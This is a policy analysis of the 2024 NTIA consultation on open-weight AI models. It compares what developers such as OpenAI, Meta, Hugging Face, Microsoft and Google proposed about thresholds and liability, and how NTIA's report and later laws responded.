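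Databricks' focus on deployers works when a bank uses a model to assess loans, because a regulator can find and punish the bank, but it does little about a hacker who deploys the model privately. Google also wanted responsibility to fall close to the final use, but was much more cautious about releasing the most advanced models.

EleutherAI argued that restrictions on open weights would have serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. It stressed that people who understand a particular use can study a model's internal behaviour and search its training data for signs that the model is unsuitable for that use. Research on memorisation that used EleutherAI's models is a good example. Unlike Meta, EleutherAI made its training data open.

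IBM argued more generally that open innovation improves safety, transparency and American competitiveness. The satellite model it built with NASA is an example of such innovation, but it is not a frontier model.

### The charge that AI companies exaggerate risk

According to the Open Source Initiative, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged NTIA to be wary of generalised claims about the risks of open models, especially from companies that wanted to protect themselves from competition. Economists call the broader danger regulatory capture, in which an industry or a few powerful companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

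A company that charges for access to its models does gain if the government prevents a rival from giving away a good substitute. GitHub also criticized the evidence, saying that leading developers had published some of their tests but not the ones they used to argue that open models might need restrictions. Outsiders therefore had to trust companies with a financial interest in the outcome.

Google's comment is the critics' best example. It suggested that before releasing the weights of their most capable models, developers might have to offer them through an API, or in some other controlled way, for an extended period without a major safety incident. Google already had the computers and staff for this, but a small non-profit might not. The presumption against release would also apply to frontier models that competed with Gemini, while Google could keep releasing the much smaller Gemma.

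The large companies' comments do not fit the accusation well. OpenAI, the most obvious target, played down the biological risk from GPT-4, whereas a company trying to frighten the government would have played it up. OpenAI also wanted expensive closed models to undergo the same risk assessment as open ones. Google warned the Commerce Department in a footnote to be cautious about restricting releases before anyone had defined the danger precisely. Microsoft's possible restrictions on weapons-related abilities would also have applied to its closed models.

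MIRI and the Center for AI Policy, which had no models to protect from competition, made the most direct calls for limits. Andreessen Horowitz had led a large investment in Mistral AI a few months before the consultation, and start-ups generally benefit from free models, so its motives were no less self-interested than those of the companies it criticised. Meta had as strong a reason to play down the risks as OpenAI had to exaggerate them.

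None of this rules out private lobbying, which would not appear in a public comment. A company's motive is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't prove that a risk is imaginary. Google warned that nobody can recall published weights, and this would be just as true if Google had said it only to protect Gemini.

### Anthropic in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic does not appear in the Open Source Initiative's list of responses, but the list is incomplete, so the company may still have submitted one. Its absence from the list also doesn't show what it thought about open weights at the time.

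Anthropic's later position is clearer. In July 2026, American officials were considering action against Chinese developers, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the White House could impose sanctions on those that publish the weights of frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good" that costs users nothing except the computing needed to run them.

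Amodei instead wanted the government to control exports of powerful AI chips, prevent companies from copying closed models through distillation on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. His proposal to test both kinds resembles what OpenAI had told NTIA two years earlier.

Amodei's statement opposes a blanket ban, but its qualification about "dangerous capabilities" makes it compatible with keeping a particular model closed if that model fails a test. As with OpenAI's proposal, the same test could still block more open releases than closed ones.

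Anthropic can be suspected of self-interest here too, because limits on chips and distillation would hinder its Chinese competitors, several of which give their models away. A week before the SiliconANGLE article, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3. According to the article, there was no evidence that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Still, a developer that spends heavily on a model has a legitimate complaint if a rival copies it, and chip controls may also serve national security.

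Microsoft more openly favoured open-weight models in the same debate, signing Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* with Meta, IBM, Mozilla and others. The letter opposed additional restrictions on these models and argued that free models let organisations save expensive frontier systems for the problems that need them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further when he shared it, writing that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Databricks told NTIA something similar in 2024. The position suits Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both.

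## What rules did each developer ask for?

None of the seven companies compared here asked for a general ban on publishing model weights. They disagreed about which models should be subject to special requirements, and several wanted the government to wait for better tests before imposing any. In the table, an empty cell means the company took no clear position. The entries for IBM and Databricks are based on the Open Source Initiative's brief summaries, so their empty cells are weak evidence that those companies took no clear position.

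| Developer | Should rules restrict open weights as such? | Who assesses a model before release? | What triggers a duty? | What should hosting sites do? | Who is responsible for misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, the same assessment for open and closed models | The developer | A cost of hundreds of millions of dollars | | |
| Meta | No, keep restrictions to a minimum | The developer, using common standards | Risky uses, not computing power | Could show whether a model meets accepted benchmarks | Everyone in the chain, with a focus on the end use |
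| Hugging Face | No, target harmful uses of any model | The developer, with independent outside testing | Use, type of deployment and scale | Moderate content and require documentation, as it does itself | |
| Microsoft | Only if capabilities are dangerous enough, and then for closed models too | The developer, and whoever adopts the model | Capabilities that an expert agency defines | | Mainly whoever puts a model to a high-risk use |
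| Google | Possibly, for a future class of dangerous models | The developer | Dangerous capabilities, perhaps with a narrow computing test | | Usually whoever is closest to the end use |
| IBM | No, preserve open innovation | | | | |
| Databricks | No, even at the frontier | | Consumer-facing or high-risk deployment | | The deployer |

Many of these entries describe good practice rather than laws the company wanted Congress to pass. OpenAI wrote that developers "should" assess their most expensive models, but did not say the government should require them to. It praised the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

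### OpenAI's cost threshold

OpenAI thought developers should assess a model for catastrophic risk if it costs "on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more" to create, and should reduce any high risk they find before releasing the model in any form. It did not expect such assessments for cheaper models.

OpenAI feared that the expense of a thorough assessment would discourage small developers. A hypothetical $1 million assessment would equal 0.5% of the cost of a $200 million model but half the cost of a $2 million one. OpenAI also thought that cheap models were much less likely to be catastrophic, even after likely advances in fine-tuning.

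OpenAI did not name any models that would cross the line. It also did not say whether the cost of a model includes salaries, failed experiments and research, or only the final training run. The final run is the easiest part to estimate:

cost ≈ (operations ÷ operations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that in training. One chip therefore performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. At $2 an hour, a low rental price for 2024, the results are:

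| Model or threshold | Operations | Cost of final training run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, largest version | 8.4 × 10^23 | $1.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million |
| Executive order's reporting threshold | 10^26 | $140 million |

These figures are rough. Doubling the rental price would double all of them, and Meta trained Llama 2 on older chips. The operation count for Llama 3.1 405B is Meta's own figure, which is slightly above the rule-of-thumb estimate. But none of these open-weight models comes close to a training cost of $200 million. Among closed models, NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million, and Stanford's AI Index for 2024 estimated $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

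OpenAI's proposal would therefore have covered Gemini Ultra. If research counts toward cost, it would probably have covered GPT-4 too, and might have covered Llama 3.1 405B. It would have exempted Llama 2, Databricks' DBRX, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi models and Stable Diffusion.

The exemption mostly protected OpenAI's competitors, including universities and start-ups that gave their models away. This fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI wanted to use regulation to stop free models from taking its customers. But the proposal also suited OpenAI, which already had a system for assessing its own models and would have had little extra work. Meta would probably have come under the rule before long, since it told NTIA that the next generation of language models might cost over $1 billion to train.

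The main weakness of a cost threshold is that good models keep getting cheaper. Based on Epoch AI's computing estimates and the same $2 an hour, the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $8 million, yet the model scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch's index. GPT-5's final run cost only about $90 million by this method, so a threshold that counted only the final run could miss it. Counting research as well would cover GPT-5 but would probably still exempt many cheap models that are nearly as capable.

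### Is computing power any better?

The executive order's reporting requirement used a threshold based on computing power instead of money. Computing power becomes less expensive as chips improve. If the price of a chip-hour halves, $200 million pays for twice as much training. A fixed cost threshold would then exempt larger models, while a fixed computing threshold would apply to more developers. OpenAI's cost threshold was thus better for small companies, and the order's computing threshold was better for a government that wanted to keep track of powerful models.

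Meta rejected computing power as a long-term measure of risk. It argued that a small fine-tuned model could be dangerous, and that better methods and falling costs would let developers get the same results with much less computing than the order's threshold. Later evidence supports this. Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated computing, and the clearest harm from open weights in 2024 came from an image generator with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

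Meta overstated its case when it said that computing power does not correlate with the ability to cause risks beyond those of existing technology. When a developer trains several models in the same way, the larger ones are usually more capable, as in Meta's own Llama 2 family. More capable models are not always more dangerous, but a model that can do very little is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

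Computing power also has a practical advantage that Meta did not discuss. A developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A regulator could use it to decide which models to examine closely, then base any restrictions on the test results. This would spare harmless large models from restriction, but it would miss small models that are dangerous.

Google wanted the government, developers and others to first describe specific threats, and then agree on which capabilities would trigger more testing, stronger cybersecurity or other measures. It said regulators might also apply a narrow computing-power test to the most advanced models. But it warned against restricting releases based on computing power alone, because that could block useful models without good evidence of danger.

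Hugging Face objected to any threshold based on one number. It raised problems with enforcement and verification, and it expected developers to adapt to such a threshold. For example, a company could stop training just below 10^26 operations and improve the model in ways the rule does not count. The cost of a model is even easier to adjust, since a company that owns its chips has some freedom to decide how much of their price to assign to each project.

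### Standards first, says Meta

Meta wanted NIST to establish common standards before the government required developers to meet any particular benchmark. Its proposal had roughly three stages:

1. Researchers, companies and NIST agree on the threats that matter and on repeatable ways to test for them.
2. They set standard thresholds for the results.
3. Developers use the results to reduce risks and decide whether to release a model.

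Meta's list of subjects for testing included weapons, violent crime, child sexual exploitation, privacy, elections and self-harm. The company wrote that responsible developers should carry out robust assessments and provide minimum safeguards. But it called mandatory benchmarks "premature", because a bad test could become law and soon be out of date, and because results would be hard to compare if different governments required different tests.

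This was a reasonable concern in 2024. Meta's CyberSecEval measured whether models agreed to help with hacking, and a law that required a good score would have rewarded refusals that users could remove by fine-tuning. Meta also did not want red-teaming to be compulsory for every model. It noted that a conventional red-team test of computer security cost between $10,000 and $85,000, and that the results depended on what the testers knew.

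Meta did not say how good the standards had to be, or how long the government should wait for them. A company that benefits from having no binding rules can keep finding flaws in the tests. The plan also relied on the AI Safety Institute, a young institution with an uncertain future. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Meta could have proposed a temporary requirement until better standards were ready, such as having developers publish whatever tests they had run.

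On misuse, Meta wanted the law to distinguish between the company that trains a model, the developer who adapts it, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it. Most duties would depend on how the model is used. A government agency that uses a model to decide social security claims, for example, would have to meet a higher standard of fairness and give people a way to challenge mistakes. This is sensible, since the same model could do little harm when summarising the agency's press releases.

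The approach also suited Meta's business, because rules on use would fall largely on the organisations that downloaded Llama. Some would still have applied to Meta, which also deployed AI in WhatsApp and Instagram.

Meta asked little of hosting sites, suggesting that they could tell users whether a model, open or closed, had met accepted benchmarks. It also referred NTIA to an industry submission about the harm that could result if the government applied "know your customer" rules to cloud providers, requiring them to identify their clients. Such rules would cost money and reduce privacy. But people often need rented computers to run a large open model, and a cloud provider that knows its customers has a better chance of stopping a criminal among them.

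Meta asked Congress for bipartisan federal legislation based on common standards, so that companies would not face different rules in each state. It also asked the government to resist foreign laws that discriminate against American companies or force them to hand over parts of their models.

### Hugging Face on disclosure and scale

Hugging Face proposed starting with voluntary reporting, in which developers would disclose which replicable evaluations they had run for a range of risks. An evaluation is replicable if someone else can run the same test on the same version of the model, with the same settings, and get a similar result. Red-teaming is harder to replicate because it depends on what the particular testers thought to try.

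Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's study of biological threats exactly either, because OpenAI kept most of the tasks secret. Hugging Face's approach works better for tests of bias or insecure code. But if developers publish the questions, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make high scores less meaningful.

Alongside voluntary measures, Hugging Face wanted strong transparency requirements for all commercial products and stricter rules for some uses than for others. It thought models should face extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, if they run on extensive cloud computing because of their size or number of users.

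Scale is a useful addition to the debate because a minor fault can do a lot of harm in a popular product. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, then:

- with 10,000 conversations a day, this happens about once every 100 days
- with 100 million conversations a day, it happens about 100 times a day

A rule based on training costs would treat the two cases the same if both products used the same model, but Hugging Face's rule would require closer scrutiny of the second.

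The scale rule works less well against deliberate misuse, because someone who runs an image generator at home to make fake sexual pictures uses hardly any cloud computing. Hugging Face relied on other measures against such misuse, such as policies against harmful uses and its own moderation. The rule would mostly have affected companies with large AI services, such as OpenAI and Google, rather than Hugging Face, whose main business was distributing models. This matches Hugging Face's interests, but people who use popular products do need protection.

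Hugging Face required documentation for anything on its site with more than 10,000 downloads. It gave this as an example of its own practice and did not ask the government to impose it on others. The cut-off spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but a model that helps people make weapons could do serious damage well before reaching it.

Hugging Face also wanted one American organisation to be accountable for standards and requirements, and suggested NIST. The company pointed to the European Union's AI Office, which can decide case by case that a model presents a systemic risk. Officials with that power can respond to a small but dangerous model that a fixed threshold would miss. But developers would find it harder to know in advance which rules apply to them.

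### Should the deployer carry the responsibility?

Microsoft, Google, Meta and Databricks all wanted those who deploy models to carry much of the responsibility. Microsoft wrote that policies should place the burden on those best able to bear it, such as companies that implement high-risk uses. Google argued that the business closest to the user is better placed to prevent misuse because it can see what is happening.

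That is true of many precautions, such as checking whether a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants. But sometimes the model's developer can act more cheaply. Suppose that removing illegal images from the training data costs the developer $1 million, while each of 1,000 deployers would have to spend $50,000 on filters to get the same protection. The totals are:

- developer: $1 million
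- deployers: 1,000 × $50,000 = $50 million

In this invented case, the law should require the developer to act because some users will not install any filters, even though the deployers know more about their users. Google partly accepted this point, as it wanted rules or other frameworks to ensure that developers of open models follow good safety practices.

These views suited companies that supplied models to other businesses. Google also told NTIA that clearer liability rules would encourage investment in open models. This is plausible, because a company may hesitate to give away a model if it could be liable for anything others do with it. But a company that is never liable has less reason to make its model safe.

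Microsoft suggested that the federal government require safety and security measures in the AI systems it buys, as a way to influence developers without regulating them all. President Biden took the same approach in a 2021 order on cybersecurity, which encouraged software companies to adopt NIST's practices for secure development. Suppliers that changed their products for the government would often sell the improved versions to everyone else.

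This would work well for companies that want government contracts, and Microsoft was already a major supplier. It would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away and has no government customers. For the most dangerous models, Microsoft therefore considered direct controls, with an appropriate agency deciding which capabilities matter. The Department of Energy, for example, could define those related to nuclear weapons. The government might then license either the model or the computers that run it.

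A licence for the computers could affect Microsoft's own cloud business, so this part of the comment is hard to explain as self-interest. Such a licence could also be more effective than one for the developer once the weights are public, if the model is too large to run at home.

IBM was less specific. It wanted the government to preserve open innovation, which suited its business of publishing models and selling services to companies that used them. IBM and Meta had also founded the AI Alliance, a group of more than 80 organisations, which told NTIA that independent research on marginal risk should shape regulation. That statement does not show what IBM itself thought about thresholds or liability.

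### What Meta and OpenAI did next

Meta's comment had asked that everyone be free to publish model weights. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that open-source AI was the best way forward. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark on its AI app and website, with a private preview of an API, but did not release the weights.

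The change does not contradict what Meta told NTIA, since Meta had said that some models should stay closed for safety or business reasons. But it weakens the broader claim that American leadership depended on the availability of American open models. If Meta believed that claim, it still put other considerations first.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, also set a threshold: the company would not release a model it judged to pose a high risk of catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI had described a similar system in 2024. Meta's framework is consistent with its objection to mandatory benchmarks, because the framework is voluntary and the company can revise it at any time.

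OpenAI moved in the other direction. In January 2025, soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company needed a different open-source strategy. In August it published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI reported that training the larger one took 2.1 million H100 hours. At $2 an hour, that is:

2.1 million × $2 = $4.2 million

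The final training run for gpt-oss cost far less than the threshold in OpenAI's comment, but OpenAI still fine-tuned the model to test how dangerous it could become. OpenAI deserves credit for doing more than it had asked of others, but its decision to test gpt-oss also suggests that cost is a poor guide to which open models need testing.

OpenAI and Meta both opposed California's SB 1047, the first serious attempt to turn a similar threshold into law. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train, as well as some expensive fine-tuning. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI said that the federal government should handle such risks, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage open releases.

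OpenAI's opposition to the bill was consistent with its comment in the narrow sense that the comment had not asked for state legislation. But the bill exempted cheap models, as OpenAI had wanted, and set a threshold fairly close to the one OpenAI had proposed. The company was evidently more comfortable with the threshold as a professional norm than as a rule a state could enforce. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly on the grounds that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Meta and Hugging Face had made the same argument about thresholds.

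A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on transparency. It requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and publish information about new models, and it places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but does not ban open weights. Meta called the law a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards consistent state and federal rules. The law spares small developers, as OpenAI wanted, and requires something like the disclosure that Hugging Face wanted, but it uses the measure of computing power that Meta had rejected.

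Axios reported that NTIA left room in 2024 for restrictions "if warranted". In July 2026, Meta, Microsoft and IBM signed Nvidia's letter against additional restrictions, so all three still broadly held their 2024 positions. SiliconANGLE reported on calls for regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse instead of blanket bans, which is close to what Meta had told NTIA. Meta signed the letter even though it had moved away from releasing weights openly with Muse Spark.

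## What did the NTIA report decide, and whose arguments did it use?

In July 2024 NTIA concluded that it had too little evidence to say either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It also could not tell whether open models added more risk than benefit, because the models were changing too fast. It therefore advised the government to let developers keep publishing weights, but to watch for signs of danger and keep the option of restricting certain future models.

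This finding left companies free to publish models the next day, while anyone who wanted to stop them still had to produce evidence. NTIA wrote in one passage that the government could restrict a class of models if the risks "sufficiently" outweighed the benefits, and in another that the risks had to outweigh them "substantially". It defined neither word, so developers could not know how dangerous a model would have to be before the government could restrict it.

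### Did NTIA endorse open models?

Part of the confusion came from NTIA itself. NTIA (2024) headlined its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". In the headline of a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) put monitoring first and described the policy as not mandating restrictions. Journalists split in the same way. Nextgov's headline, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), presents the agency as an advocate of openness, while FedScoop opened with the advice to monitor risks and be ready to act.

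The press release was partly right. NTIA wanted the government to support openness through research funding, diplomacy and possibly subsidies. But it rejected promoting open models as the main policy, and it wanted the government to be able to compel audits. It also went beyond simply endorsing open models by recommending criteria for deciding which models should be tested before developers publish their weights.

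The fact sheet advised against restrictions "for currently available systems", which could suggest that the advice did not cover new models. In the report, NTIA supported developers who chose to publish weights "at this time", so companies could also release new models until the government changed the policy.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

The first of three policies NTIA considered was to restrict the availability of weights. The government could ban publication, control exports, license the companies that receive weights, or require a staged release. It could also limit access to closed models through APIs. Restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data away from someone who wanted to make a weapon, and might slow rival states.

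NTIA countered that restrictions could hold back safety research, drive investment abroad, miss harmful models too small for the legal definition, and fail to stop the risk if other countries kept publishing models. It acknowledged that targeted restrictions might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones, but it did not define one and compare it with monitoring. This is a serious gap, because a ban on publishing models trained on data about dangerous viruses would affect almost no chatbots.

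The second policy was to monitor models continuously and build the capacity to respond. This would give the government time to hire experts, and let the public use open models in the meantime. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive and could burden small companies, and that compulsory disclosure might expose trade secrets. It also acknowledged that if the government monitored badly, it could spend a lot of money without making anyone much safer.

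The third option was to accept or promote openness. The government could leave safety to the industry, where OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks for managing risk, or it could favour open models through subsidies and government purchasing. Either approach would spare developers the burden of regulation. But NTIA thought this policy would make it harder for the government to understand the risks, and that promoting open models could make many of them worse.

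NTIA chose monitoring, along with some of the third policy's support for openness. Its main reason was that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was wise. This is only partly convincing. Under a ban on more powerful models, researchers would have learned less about how the public uses and alters those models, but they could have kept studying Llama 2 and Mixtral, and the government could have arranged for them to study unpublished models in a secure facility.

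### The three steps

NTIA's plan had three steps:

1. Collect evidence about what models can do and how people use them.
2. Compare that evidence with thresholds set for each risk.
3. Act if the evidence crosses a threshold.

For the first step, NTIA wanted independent or government audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than any open model, as an early warning about future open models. Government agencies would do their own research and fund outside researchers, who would also get access to some closed models. The plan covered social effects as well as technical ones, so economists and lawyers would work alongside computer scientists.

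The government would then keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more indicators, each with a threshold, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to change things outside the computer, or social, such as how widely people had adopted a system. If an indicator reached its threshold, the government would have to consider acting but could decide not to. NTIA did not set any thresholds.

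It did list ten factors that could help define which models to watch. They include size, training data and computing power, but also how many people use a model and whether it can do things its developer did not train it to do. One example shows why NTIA did not want to rely on size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, beat the largest Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks with about a ninth of the parameters:

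8 / 70 ≈ 0.11

The older, weaker model was large enough for the legal definition, and the newer one was not.

In an endnote, NTIA also discussed a rule of thumb from a former chief executive of the AI company Mosaic, that the cost of training a model of given ability falls to a quarter every year. If so, a model that costs $100 million today will cost this much in three years:

$100 million × (1/4)^3 ≈ $1.6 million

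NTIA saw that this could justify either a narrower or a broader rule. The government cannot police thousands of people who can afford to train a model, so it might concentrate on fewer models. But small models would become more dangerous, which is a reason to cover more of them. Either way, a restriction on a particular ability would probably get harder to enforce every year.

The third step could include banning the publication of certain weights or ordering hosting sites not to carry them. NTIA suggested the Export Administration Act as one possible legal basis but did not examine it in detail. NTIA also allowed for responses that do not restrict the weights.

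### How long is the runway?

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when the best closed models gain an ability and when open models match it. A restriction works best during this period.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models would take to catch up with closed ones. Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. NTIA quoted all three but wrote only that open models were likely to catch up "within months or years", which is too vague for planning.

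The consultation itself is a rough guide to how fast the government moves. NTIA published its report 274 days after President Biden signed the order that asked for it. If deciding on a restriction took equally long, the time left before open models caught up would be:

- with a lag of 18 months: 548 − 274 = 274 days
- with a lag of 4 months: 122 − 274 = −152 days

Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for early 2026. At that speed, the government would finish about five months too late. It could act faster in an emergency, and it would gain time if developers let it test closed models before their release, as NTIA recommended. But monitoring at the pace of an ordinary consultation would mostly document problems after they had happened.

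### A grid for weapons

The report's appendix is the most concrete part of the plan. NTIA imagined a model that increases the number of people able to make a weapon. Evaluators would first test the best open and closed models. Specialists would then judge how much training a person still needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The answers lead to a cell in a grid, which lists possible responses:

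| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C | B or C |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | B |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | A | A | Do nothing | Do nothing |

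A restricts both the open weights of certain classes of models and access to closed versions. B restricts the materials, and C controls what data customers can use to fine-tune closed models through an API.

Restrictions on models are an option in 11 of the 16 cells. In two of those, they are the only option, because the materials are already heavily regulated and the model would help people with little training. The government would do nothing in three cells, where making the weapon still requires an advanced degree and materials under some control.

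NTIA stressed that the grid only illustrated how decisions might work. The grid is still useful because it commits officials to a list of responses before a crisis, while companies have less reason to argue about a particular product. It also treats open and closed models together, as OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted.

The grid omits a model's benefits, though NTIA said elsewhere that thresholds should account for them. It also does not distinguish a weapon that could kill ten people from one that could kill a million, so evaluators would need separate grids for different weapons. Response C would do little if the dangerous model were already open.

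Filling in the grid would also be difficult. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 scored written plans, and the later trials with novices used harmless laboratory tasks. Neither shows who could make a working weapon, and no responsible researcher would test that directly. Officials would have to rely on specialists' judgement, and the specialists might well disagree about which column a model belongs in.

### Whose comments did NTIA cite?

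The report has 286 endnotes, and many of them cite or quote comments from the consultation. These are the numbers of endnotes that cite the comments of ten developers and hosting companies:

| Company or group | Endnotes | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | How weights spread, cheaper hardware, research, degrees of openness, the lag |
| Google | 4 | Degrees of openness, safety research, testing, misuse |
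| IBM | 4 | Competition, outside scrutiny, cooperation between agencies and between countries |
| Databricks | 4 | Marginal risk, the lag, transparency, the harm a ban would do |
| GitHub | 4 | How people find weights, marginal risk, diversity of developers, efficiency |
| EleutherAI | 4 | Safety research, the lag |
| OpenAI | 2 | The hackers it cut off, uncertainty about catastrophic risks |
| Microsoft | 2 | Marginal risk, the failure of safeguards |
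| Meta | 2 | Marginal risk, the lag |
| Stability AI | 2 | The lag, costs for small businesses |

No endnote cites a comment from Anthropic. NTIA mentioned the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal safety policy similar to OpenAI's, but Anthropic's policy was a public document and not a submission to the consultation.

NTIA used some of the comments as evidence. EleutherAI's comment supplied an example of memorisation research that depended on open models, and GitHub's supplied a study that made fine-tuning cheaper. But NTIA did not always check what it quoted. For example, it repeated Stability AI's mistaken claim about how long open models took to approach GPT-2.

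More often, the comments NTIA cited were opinions. When it wrote that restrictions could slow down safety research, it cited Databricks' view that the biggest risks would come from prohibiting open weights. The view of a company about to publish its own model is weak support for a claim about research. NTIA used Google's comment to support both the value of open models for detecting bias and the warning that promoting them could speed up harm.

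NTIA cited some developers' arguments in order to answer them, most clearly OpenAI's account of the hackers it had disrupted. NTIA also quoted Meta's doubts about estimating the lag as a counterpoint to commenters who had given figures.

NTIA did not cite OpenAI's proposed cost threshold, Microsoft's suggestion of licences for dangerous models, or Google's presumption against publishing future models with dangerous abilities. It cited Meta's comment, one of the longest, only twice, and neither citation was about the benefits of openness. NTIA most often cited the comment from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, which appears in 12 endnotes. RAND's comment appears in nine. NTIA cited only these two comments in the part of the report that sets out the three steps.

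None of this shows who influenced the outcome. An official can write a conclusion first and look for a supporting quotation afterwards, or adopt a company's idea without citing it. NTIA also held two public events and met interested groups, and the endnotes omit most of what participants said. Some recommendations had other origins. NTIA had already called for independent audits in a report on AI accountability in March 2024, the month comments were due. NTIA also cited an article by Narayanan and Kapoor for the idea that safety depends on more than the model, and Microsoft had quoted the same authors. NTIA and Microsoft may agree on this point simply because both read the same article.

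The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which is outside the industry, took one of the positions closest to NTIA's final one. It did not want export controls on models in 2024, but wanted the government to prepare them in case they became necessary. Although NTIA quoted this in an endnote about uncertainty, the two groups could easily have reached the same compromise independently.

### What the companies got

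| Developer | Main request | Did NTIA recommend it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The same risk assessment for expensive open and closed models | In part. It wanted tests of both, but set no cost threshold |
| Meta | Common standards first, and few restrictions | Mostly, though audits could become compulsory |
| Hugging Face | Disclosure, and rules on harmful uses | Mostly, though hosting sites could have to remove restricted weights |
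| Microsoft | Controls based on dangerous abilities, for any model | As a future option |
| Google | A higher bar for open models, and a presumption against publishing dangerous ones | In part. It wanted tests before release, but no such presumption |
| IBM | Protection for open innovation | Yes, for the time being |
| Databricks | Freedom to publish even the most advanced models | For the time being, with no promise about the future |

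Meta and Databricks got most of what they wanted immediately, because they could continue to publish model weights. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all described circumstances in which a model should stay closed or face special controls, and NTIA left those decisions to a monitoring system that did not yet exist. A company that wanted no new rules could be satisfied even if the government ignored the report, but somebody would have to carry out Google's and Microsoft's more cautious proposals.

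### The case for and against waiting

NTIA's default put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions. Supporters of open models were pleased. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024), policy director Prem Trivedi welcomed the report's attention to the benefits of open models for public safety, competition and research. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, emphasised the finding that evidence was insufficient to justify restrictions.

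The Center for Data Innovation had argued for such a default in March, saying that restrictions would fail to address the risks and would slow innovation, reduce competition and make the United States less competitive. Putting the burden on the government makes sense because otherwise officials could block a useful model by imagining a danger that nobody can disprove.

The best argument against the default is that the two possible mistakes are not equally easy to correct. A government that wrongly delays a model can allow it a year later, but nobody can recall weights that turn out to be dangerous. Suppose that p is the chance that publishing a model leads to a disaster, H is the harm, and B is the benefit people lose through a delay. If the delay would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when:

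p × H > B

Suppose a model has a 1% chance (p) of causing $100 billion in harm (H), and delaying its release would cost $500 million (B). The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the cost of the delay. Few people would call a 1% chance sufficient evidence of danger, so a rule that requires proof can allow releases whose expected harm exceeds the cost of delaying them.

The same formula can justify almost any ban if H is set high enough. Using it requires a defensible estimate of p, which nobody had in 2024, and the result changes if a similar model is already available. The Center for AI Policy's own submission offered a way to limit the problem by recommending better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive and keeping only high-risk models closed. NTIA adopted something like the first recommendation and postponed the second.

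NTIA's default of leaving model weights unrestricted was reasonable for the models of early 2024. Even MIRI, which favoured much stricter rules, thought those models probably did not pose catastrophic risks. But the default was safe for later models only if someone monitored them, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. Without that capacity, NTIA's policy would amount to the hands-off approach it had considered and rejected.

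### From monitoring to promotion

NTIA published its report less than six months before the Biden administration ended. In the administration's last full week, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, which was consistent with NTIA's advice not to restrict open models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

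President Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and NTIA had written them for President Biden, who had since left office.

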